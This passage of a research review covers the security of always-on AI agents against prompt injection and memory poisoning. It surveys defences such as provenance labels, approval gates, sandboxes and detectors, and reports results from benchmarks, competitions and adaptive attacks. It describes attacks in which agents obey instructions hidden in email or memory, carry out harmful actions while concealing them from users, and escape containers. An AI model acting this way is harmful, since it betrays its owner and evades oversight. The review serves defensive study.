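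*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with five layers of protection for OpenClaw, each designed on the assumption that earlier ones may have failed. The design includes provenance labels, approval gates and checks on whether an action fits the user's intent. The intent checks may catch attacks that the labels miss, but their reliability has to be tested by experiment.

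No one can yet determine exactly which parts of a language model's context influenced its answer. The gate and FIDES therefore assume that everything the planner saw contributed. This assumption is safe for the guarantee, but it labels many harmless actions as untrusted. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds a smaller set of messages sufficient for a comparable answer. The method then generates the answer again from only those messages, so the new answer depends on fewer sources. FIDES did not use this method in these tests.

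Implicit flows are a further limit. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents forbidden copying of confidential data but does not stop an observer from inferring something about the data from the agent's choice or order of actions. If an agent sends a routine message only when a confidential file contains a certain name, the message reveals something about the file without containing any of it. Costa and colleagues argue that a full guarantee would be too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

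CaMeL has similar gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes two faults that Garby and colleagues found in the original. First, the interpreter sometimes leaves a variable marked as trusted even though its value depends on an untrusted condition, especially when the program skips the branch that would have changed it, as in Denning's 1976 example. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and because a failure can depend on the data, repeated retries can leak information.

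*Can CaMeLs Talk?* proves that the extended system follows its control-flow plan and its security policy. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the system takes, which the paper calls branch steering. The attacker can't add an action to the plan but may be able to choose between actions already in it. This is harmless if the choice is between two polite replies, but it can do harm if the plan decides whether to pay an invoice.

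Few researchers have tested these designs against attackers who know how they work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence that enforces its rules outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attack was adapted and 2.6% afterwards. By comparison, adaptive attacks have raised success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that work inside the model's context. The result is encouraging for the general approach, but it is preliminary, has not been peer-reviewed and rests on a sample of three. The study leaves testing CaMeL for future work.

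### When almost everything is untrusted

An always-on agent constantly reads strangers' messages, and labels accumulate. Under the gate's rule, once a session includes one untrusted email, every later consequential action in it needs the owner's approval. If the home agent reads the night's mail and then takes 30 such actions a day (an assumed number), its owner receives nearly 11,000 approval requests a year. Sending messages counts as a consequential action, so a strict reading of the rule would require approval even for the agent's morning summary to its owner. FIDES avoids this particular problem by treating replies to the user as harmless.

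Starting a new session may not clear the labels, because a single untrusted note in a memory file that the agent always loads would make every session untrusted from the start. A product would have to keep such notes out of the file or load them only when necessary. OpenClaw's documented practice of leaving untrusted entries out of condensed memory would help.

People who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite earlier research in which users became desensitised to security prompts. Meta likewise notes that a design that follows its rule can fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. At night there may be nobody to ask, and the agent then has to wait or abandon the task.

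Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of FIDES, reply mainly that labels can reduce the number of approval requests. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, but an agent with labels has to ask only when a policy check fails. The group counted the approvals needed for successfully completed AgentDojo tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the model. An agent that always asked needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. The same agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

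Prudentia, the group's successor to FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that breaks no policy. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. This is the most relevant measure for an agent that works while its owner sleeps, and about two fifths of the tasks would still have failed or waited for the owner. Prudentia also doesn't reduce approval requests for an owner who has given the agent standing permission to act, because that agent currently asks for nothing and any request would be an additional one.

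Prudentia blocked all attacks in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and needed no approvals. The user tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read untrusted text.

Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is convenient, but it lacks the provenance gate's precaution of limiting each approval to one exact action. The endorsement makes the whole email trusted, including any sentence the owner skimmed. The owner has to judge ten consequences at once from text that an attacker may have written to look harmless.

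None of these experiments measured how well people judge the requests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, and their perfect security score on AgentDojo depends partly on that assumption. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work and suggest that it show the labels and the origin of the data. Maloyan and Namiot would show the action's full details but accept that people can miss something in a long text. For the health check, a short note that the reporting address came from an unknown sender would probably help more than a complete technical record.

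A strict system can only refuse when it has no person to ask. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on changing, open-ended tasks and found that all those using GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended model, which completed about 50% under attack. Most defences let very few attacks through, largely because they blocked too much. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that CaMeL was among the systems tested and that the benchmark exposed difficulties in assigning policies as well as excessive blocking.

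A designer could relax the rules by using a detector to reclassify untrusted documents as trusted, but Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee. Meta is considering oversight agents for background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Either choice would make security depend again on a model's judgement, which these designs were meant to avoid.

### False data without instructions

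An attacker doesn't always need to give the agent an instruction. A stranger's email can plant new bank details for a supplier in the agent's memory. When the owner later asks the agent to pay that supplier, the request is genuine and the plan is correct, but the account number is false.

Whether a defence stops this payment depends on what its policy requires of each detail. FIDES can require that the recipient of a message come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message itself. A similar rule for account numbers would block the payment. But the policies in the AgentDojo tests did not check whether the details of tool calls were trusted, so if the planner had decided on a payment before seeing any untrusted text, the money could have gone to an account number hidden in a variable. The provenance gate would stop the payment and ask the owner, who would see an account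 number and might have no reason to doubt it.

Quarantine does not prevent false answers either. If the agent summarises three emails, an instruction hidden in one of them can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The planner is not compromised, but the owner reads a false report. Costa and colleagues reply that a stricter policy could require the content of the outgoing message to be trusted too. That would rule out summaries of strangers' mail, which are much of what people want from the agent. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome and leaves it outside the Rule of Two. This classification is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation but not for a summary that omits a payment deadline.

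The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds redundancy by having separate models check the page's code and the screenshot. A fake cookie banner and an attack that altered pixels in the image still misled the agent. In both attacks, the agent could follow its plan and still click in the wrong place. The checkers struggled to catch fake banners without also rejecting legitimate pages.

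Labels can also be wrong about who controls a piece of data. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated the transaction's description as untrusted and its amount as trusted, and the agent changed the password because the amount was high. No attack was involved, but anyone who sends the owner money chooses the amount. Data can also be false even when its label is correct. If a criminal takes over a trusted supplier's mail account and sends new bank details, those details get a trusted label, and the payment goes through without a request for approval.

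## Experiments on AI agents

An agent without a provenance gate or a separate planner depends on its model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Researchers have no proof of how a language model will behave, so they attack agents under controlled conditions and count how often the attacks work.

### A simulated workplace

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark that Costa and colleagues later used to test FIDES. The benchmark simulates a team's Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office with mail, calendar and file storage. In each test the agent receives a legitimate task, such as summarising a day's appointments, and the tools to do it. The experimenters plant an instruction in material that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as an incoming email. The instruction serves an attacker's goal, such as sending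 a security code to a stranger.

Debenedetti and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The first version of their benchmark had only 27 goals, which gave 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Each test scores whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded. An ordinary program determines both scores by checking the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether a payment was made. A language model could judge the results with less preparation, but the planted instruction might mislead it too. Neither score means much alone, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task.

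A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones were easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Even without an attack, every model completed less than 66% of the legitimate tasks. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but always failed at one travel goal that required two unrelated actions: booking the most expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal data. Attacks also worked about half as often when the injected instruction addressed GPT-4o by another model's name.

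### Testing by competition

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve and developers train them on similar attacks. Researchers have responded partly by making the tasks harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as using longer workflows in shopping, software development and daily life. Some of the outside content contains helpful instructions, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds.

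Another response is to pay people to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside content and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

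Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these figures understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant for an agent that works at night, when nobody is reading its answers.

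For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% of these succeeded, but they eventually broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%).

Dziemian and colleagues also tried attacks that had succeeded on one model against others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the concern that one attack could compromise many agents at once. But successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model, so the outcomes were partly random.

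Robustness depended more on who trained the model than on its general ability. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, not statistically significant.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because a real attacker would rarely see the agent's conversation or know its tools. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, since the competition did not test whether an agent would store an instruction and follow it later.

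### Attacks on memory and skills

AgentDojo also resets the agent between tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that without a reset, an attacker could plant an instruction telling the agent to wait for a later task that provides the tools the attack needs. To test a persistent attack, experimenters have to plant the text in one session and look for its effect in a later one.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent keeps records of successful past tasks and looks up similar ones as examples. It also runs code it finds in documents, and one such document made it build a memory of 110 records. Ten were poisoned with recommendations for unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned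 records made up only 9% of the memory.

The result shows how a few entries can dominate a search that ranks records by similarity. Srivastava and He wrote both the 12 requests and the poisoned records, which they designed to resemble common requests. They say that the agent then adopts the shortcuts, but their figure counts only what it retrieved, not how often it acted on a poisoned record.

Experiments in 2026 counted harmful actions. *ZoneClaw* reports results for an OpenClaw-type agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four scenarios, with 15 trials in each of two settings. In one setting, a user's request triggered the later action, and in the other, a scheduled task did.

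| Scenario | Success when a user triggered it | Success when a schedule triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies of outgoing mail | 80% | 60% |
| Chat messages copied elsewhere | 87% | 100% |
| Information source replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Marketplace information corrupted | 67% | 53% |

In every successful attack in the first two scenarios, the agent also completed the legitimate task, so its owner would have seen a normal result. The scheduled setting is closest to an always-on agent at night, and attacks there succeeded without any user request. Fifteen trials are enough to show that the effect exists but too few to rank the scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the 53% result runs from about 30% to 75%.

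*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports on the planting step in more detail, with four models and 30 cases for each type of file. In OpenClaw, attacks planted text in the memory file in 53% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and in the files that hold the agent's instructions and its information about the user in 57% to 87%. The success rate for skills varied most, from 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. During the attacks on the memory file, the agents still completed 87% to 90% of their legitimate tasks.

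GPT-5.4's planting rate for the memory file was 70%, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that the same model stored only 3.3% of the attacks aimed at its timed task list. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different attacks and different files. A planting rate applies only to the attack and file tested, so a low rate in one test is little evidence of the model's general safety.

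An agent's security also depends on the software around the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Hermes Agent and finds Hermes considerably more vulnerable to every class of attack that applied to both. The study attributes this to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save and to its automatic loading of saved memory into every new session. The version of OpenClaw in the study consulted its memory only when the agent called a search tool. Automatic loading saves the owner from having to remind the agent of anything, but it also removes a step at which an attack could fail.

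Some percentages in these experiments describe only one stage of an attack. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a two-stage test of OpenClaw, the experimenters sometimes put the poisoned text into the agent's files themselves before the session began. This is a sound way to measure the second stage separately, but the rate applies only to agents that have already stored the text.

*MemSecBench* (2026) measures the planting of poisoned memories, their later exploitation and the whole attack separately. It also measures repair, which succeeds only if it removes the poisoned entry or makes it harmless while keeping every genuine memory that the agent needs. The repair measure is useful for always-on agents because an owner has a strong reason to put off cleaning an agent if the only way to do it is to erase everything the agent has learned.

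### Thirty runs of the health check

Maloyan and Namiot ran a small trial to test whether the warning that OpenClaw attaches to outside content would have stopped the health-check attack. They gave a model the exact warning, a memory note with the attacker's address inside the usual markers for outside content, and the owner's request to set up the health check from the email. In 19 of 20 runs, the model produced a valid scheduled job that would send its reports to the attacker; in the other, it produced an empty result. A two-stage variant, which the paper describes only briefly, produced the outcome the attacker wanted in 7 of 10 runs.

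| Variant | Attacker's outcome | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 19 of 20 (95%) | about 76% to 99% |
| Two-stage | 7 of 10 (70%) | about 40% to 89% |

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, and it works better than the usual textbook formula when there are few trials or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. The two intervals overlap widely, so the experiment can't show whether the second stage lowers the attack's success rate.

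The trial supports only the conclusion that, for this model and prompt, the warning was not a dependable barrier. Even the low end of the single-stage interval would be unacceptable for a security measure. But the paper reports no runs without the warning, so readers cannot tell whether the warning had any effect. All 20 single-stage runs used the same scenario, and their results varied because the model chooses its words with some randomness. The interval therefore covers that randomness but not the effect of a differently worded email or a different model.

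The choice of model could greatly change the result. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of document processing rather than agents, compares five models' responses to the same kinds of injected text. The average attack success rate was 89.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Maloyan and Namiot describe their model only as a "frontier-class reasoning model" and withhold its name for peer review, so readers can't tell where it would fall in this range. They use the trial only to illustrate their argument.

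### Defences inside the model

Several defences rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Developers can put a warning in the model's context, train the model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. Many of these defences have achieved excellent results on benchmarks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The table covers only the defences against prompt injection for which the paper gives an attack success rate.

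| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | over 90% |
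| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The defences were the same in both measurements, but in the second the attacker could respond to them.

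Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised it. The first used gradients, calculating how small changes to the text would affect the model's output. The second was a language model trained to write attacks and rewarded when they succeeded. The third was an automated search that generated many variants of an attack, kept the best and altered them again. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

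Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks overstates its protection, because the attacks were written for earlier models and the defence's developers can study them or even train on them. A real attacker can abandon attacks that fail and needs to find only one that works. Many of the successful attacks on filters looked like ordinary office procedure, for example by describing the harmful action as a step required by company policy. A filter strict enough to catch such text would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

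The attacker could revise an attack many times, so a rate of 96% means that attacks eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario. It doesn't measure the chance that a single message will work. The search against filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing to someone's agent would not see. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

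### Developers' own figures

Developers have reported large improvements in the models themselves. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. These results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
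| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, the IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta), the IPI benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), the IPI benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

The Opus 4.5 row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 row comes from SuperAlign, a blog that quotes the system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for the remaining four rows. Only those four can be compared with one another, since they all come from the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark.

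On that benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. This is good evidence that training can make a model much harder to attack, and that an owner's choice of model affects an agent's security. But a single attempt against Opus 5 still succeeds at twice the 0.1% rate that gave a 78% risk over 1,500 independent inputs in the exposure calculation.

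The Opus 4.5 figures confirm that real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt would grow to about 99% within 100 attempts, but the benchmark recorded 63%. Some scenarios evidently resist repeated attacks. Developers should report the success rate for repeated attempts as well as for one, since 4.7% and 63% would give a buyer very different impressions.

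The objection to fixed attacks also applies to the IPI benchmark, because prepared attacks only measure how a new model handles what people have already discovered. TechFeed describes the benchmark as a set of 1,130 broadly effective attacks in 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI security institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score.

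Anthropic has also tested Opus 4.8 against an adaptive automated attacker built by Gray Swan. According to VentureBeat, the attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% once Anthropic turned on additional safeguards. The rate without those safeguards is 14 times the 0.5% that the same model recorded on the IPI benchmark. The scenarios also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but Nasr and colleagues would predict a higher rate under adaptive attack.

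For agents that use a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. This is the strongest result so far, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what such agents encounter. Even if they were, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 3%.

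Comparisons between system cards can also mislead. SuperAlign quotes an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, yet 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The difference is more likely due to a stronger attacker or harder scenarios than to a sudden decline in the model's resistance.

Attackers get stronger, in part because they can use the same models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes tests in which language models attacked two of Google's models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, with success measured at 150 attempts. More capable models were better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, was better than weaker models at rewording an injection to avoid suspicion. A developer's figure for attack success will therefore soon be out of date, even if the model never changes, because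 newer attacks will be stronger than the ones tested.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments last for one task or two sessions, but a home agent may run for a year. Xu and Chen list the lack of long-term evaluation among the main gaps in agent security research. A test with one planted email can't detect an attack that could arrive in parts, in separate messages over several months, or many small influences that could slowly change the agent's habits over that time.

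The agents in these tests also have little accumulated memory. *MemSecBench* starts its matched comparisons from a clean state, and the memory in *MemoryGraft* held 110 records. Clean starts make experiments repeatable, but they don't show how an attack would work among thousands of old notes. Genuine notes might crowd out a poisoned one, or the agent might copy the poisoned one into summaries and skills until it is hard to find. A two-session test can't show which is more likely.

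The experiments also lack real owners. The experimenters make the later request that triggers an attack, but a real owner may never make it, or may notice the odd address. Real owners can also increase the risk by giving the agent wider access than any benchmark does.

Finally, the attackers in these tests may have more computing power, more feedback and less to lose than someone attacking the home agent. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has ample computing power, and they treat a defence as broken even if breaking it takes a cluster of processors a whole day. That is the right standard for protecting something valuable, but a criminal might not devote a day's computing to one household's mailbox. In the Gray Swan competition, participants made 8,648 successful attacks for a prize fund of $40,000, or less than $5 each, not counting their time. They saw the agent's responses at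 once and risked nothing by failing, whereas a stranger who writes to the home agent usually sees no response, and every failed message stays in the mailbox as evidence.

These obstacles are smaller for anyone who attacks many people at once. An attacker can install a copy of an open-source agent, practise on it in private and send out only the attack that worked, so the effort of developing it is spread over all the recipients. Finding out whether criminals are doing this requires incident reports rather than experiments.

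Testing is moving closer to agents in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan offers large prizes for indirect prompt injections against production agent software. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic test of its kind.

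## Experiments on operating-system defences

A language model cannot change a file or open a network connection by itself. The agent software must request these actions from the operating system, which can refuse the request, record it or copy the file before it is changed. These defences stay in place after a prompt injection has misled the model. How much they help depends on whether the attack needs something the owner could have forbidden in advance.

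### What isolation achieves

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that each component of an agent run in a sandbox, with a limited view of the files, a list of permitted network addresses and no passwords or keys unless someone has granted them. A Linux container can provide much of this.

A container could limit the home agent's connections to the mail provider, the chat service and the company that runs the model. The health-check attack could still create the daily job, but the job could not send its report to the stranger's web address. An attempt to read the owner's tax records would also fail if they were stored outside the container. The operating system can block both steps without identifying them as an attack, because this agent never needs that address or those records.

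Isolation can also keep keys away from the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, leaves the keys with a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks each outgoing request and adds the key only if the owner's policy allows the request. A misled agent can still misuse the account through permitted requests, but it can't send the key to an attacker for use on another computer.

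Permitted channels such as outgoing mail remain open to abuse, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their design's guarantees. A sandbox also fails if a skill can call a helper program that runs outside it.

Agents have broken out of containers and virtual machines (computers simulated in software) through configuration mistakes and bugs. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore put the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines and rely on the processor's hardware to keep them apart. Files and network traffic can leave the agent's machine only through the supervisor. An agent that takes over its machine's operating system is still subject to the supervisor's policy and can't alter the supervisor's log. In a prototype, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%. The group measured speed and checked that the system worked but didn't count the attacks it stopped,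 so its claim of stronger protection rests on the design and on trust in the hardware and firmware.

### Attacks that cross no boundary

An owner can't lock an agent out of its own memory, because the agent has to update it. Self-state attacks use this access to corrupt an agent's memory, instructions or configuration. The note saved in the health-check attack is one example, and it is also the first half of a sleeper channel. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies what the operating system can do about self-state attacks.

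Let R be a piece of stored state, A(R) the changes to it that an attacker causes, and L(R) the legitimate ones. Let π(x) be the information about a change x that a particular defence receives. The difficulty arises when

there exist a ∈ A(R) and ℓ ∈ L(R) such that π(a) = π(ℓ).

For example, the owner tells the agent in the chat that the plumber has a new phone number, and the agent adds a line to its memory file. Later, a stranger's email gives a false number for the electrician, and the agent adds another line. Both times, the same program, running under the same account, appends the same number of bytes to the same file. A defence that receives only these facts has to allow both changes or block both.

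Chen and colleagues don't claim that every self-state attack has a legitimate counterpart, or that no defence could do better with more information. Software that read the two lines could detect that their text differs. But both look like ordinary phone numbers, so it would also need the source of each, which provenance labels record.

### Design of the experiment

Chen and colleagues built a small agent modelled on OpenClaw and ran it on Linux. They classified attacks by target (memory, instructions or configuration), by method (modifying, adding, deleting or making a file unreadable) and by size, from a whole file down to four bytes or less. Four bytes are enough to alter a digit or switch a setting on. The valid combinations give 23 attack types. The classification also covers timing, including attacks spread over many small writes, but they tested only single changes.

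Normal activity came from coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance workloads. The researchers recorded everything with five Linux monitoring sources. Inotify and fanotify report changes to files, while auditd, eBPF and Sysdig record system calls and the processes that make them. In a separate check, the five sources together recorded all 16 tested combinations of operation and target, so missed attacks are unlikely to be due to gaps in the monitoring.

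The main comparison used 55 attack runs and 60 normal sessions. Of the normal sessions, 32 changed the agent's stored state. In 35 of the attack runs, planted text led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful operation directly under the agent's account.

The study therefore assumes that an agent is already acting for the attacker and measures what happens next. It does not measure how often a hostile email succeeds in compromising an agent, which varies widely between models.

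### Prevention: file controls

Chen and colleagues tested five ways of protecting the agent's main memory file. They tried to overwrite, append to, truncate, replace and delete the file, and to restore its write permission before overwriting it.

| Control | Operations blocked | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | 3 of 6 | Replacing, deleting, restoring permission |
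| Read-only file owned by the administrator | 4 of 6 | Replacing, deleting |
| Immutable flag | 6 of 6 | None |
| AppArmor | 6 of 6 | None |
| Landlock | 6 of 6 | None |

The read-only settings leave gaps because Linux treats replacing or deleting a file as a change to the folder that contains it. An agent that can write to the folder can therefore replace or delete a file it can't edit. The immutable flag, which blocks all changes to a file, prevents this, as do AppArmor and Landlock, two Linux systems that restrict what a program may do. But these three controls also rejected a direct update that the operator had approved, so none of the five blocked every attack while allowing legitimate updates.

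How much a complete lock disrupts an agent depends on the agent's work. In the coding workload, sessions changed an average of 0.15 stored items, and most changed none. An owner could reasonably keep such an agent's memory locked and unlock it for rare updates. Sessions in the operations workload changed an average of 2.09 items, so a permanent lock would interfere with most of that agent's work.

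### Detection: coverage against false alarms

The table shows how many attack runs and normal sessions each detector flagged.

| Detector | What it flags | Attacks flagged | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a protected file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match a written rule | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
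| UNICORN | Unusual patterns of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical, all workloads together | Unusual size or timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical, one baseline per workload | Unusual size or timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned features of writes | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Learned features of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
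| FIGS, a sum of small trees | Learned features of writes | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The rates in this table have different denominators because UNICORN's software could not process every run and the last five methods work only on attacks that include a write of measurable size. CART flagged 65% of the attacks it could assess, but only 27% of all 55 attacks. Its 5% false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 13.3%. The 60 normal sessions came from 20 scenarios, each run three times.

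AIDE flagged all 32 normal sessions that changed the agent's stored state and none of the other 28. An AIDE alarm therefore means that the agent has updated itself, which its owner wants it to do. STIDE flagged every attack, but it also flagged 26 of the 28 normal sessions that did not change the stored state, so its alarms are almost worthless as warnings.

The monitoring was much better at reconstructing events. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks with matching clean runs and identified the changed file and the responsible process in all 42 runs. In 12 of the 13 attacks where the planted text arrived in a file, they could trace a path from reading that file to writing the memory. They found the same kind of path in all 13 comparable clean runs, because agents constantly read files and make notes. These records would help an investigator who already suspects a particular note, but they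 don't show which note is suspicious.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a group of agents makes 2,000 legitimate writes a day and suffers one attack in 100 days. A detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate writes and catches an attack with 90% probability. These are assumed numbers. Over the 100 days, it produces

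- 2,000 × 100 × 0.01 = 2,000 false alarms;
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms on average.

Someone would have to check 20 alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would barely change this ratio. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 4.5 legitimate writes in a million.

Chen and colleagues measured error rates per session rather than per write. Their normal sessions averaged 1.28 writes to stored state, so 2,000 a day would suit a company with many agents better than one household. If a home agent runs 20 sessions a day, CART's 5% rate gives about one false alarm a day, or 100 over the same period, and most owners would soon ignore the alarms.

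A false alarm is disruptive if the system responds by asking the owner or blocking the write, but it does almost no harm if the system only saves an extra copy of the memory file. A detector that is too unreliable to stop an agent could therefore still be used to trigger backups.

### Recovery: finding a clean point

Chen and colleagues compared backups kept under the agent's own account with backups kept under a separate, protected account. Both kinds restored the files after ordinary corruption. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only the protected ones survived. In another test with eight attacks, the protected backups restored the original bytes every time, and the agent passed a health check afterwards.

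In these tests, the experimenters knew which backup was clean. An owner who discovers a poisoned note after three weeks may not know when it arrived. A recent backup may contain the note, and restoring an older one discards more legitimate work. Every successful restoration in the main backup test discarded the one legitimate update made since the backup. That loss was built into the test, so it doesn't predict how much an owner would lose.

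A clean copy may also no longer exist. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hermes Agent keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default when its checkpoint feature is on. Because it makes them before changes to files, a busy agent could discard the last clean one well before anyone notices an attack. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) adds that even a technically consistent snapshot can contain a document that failed a check or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

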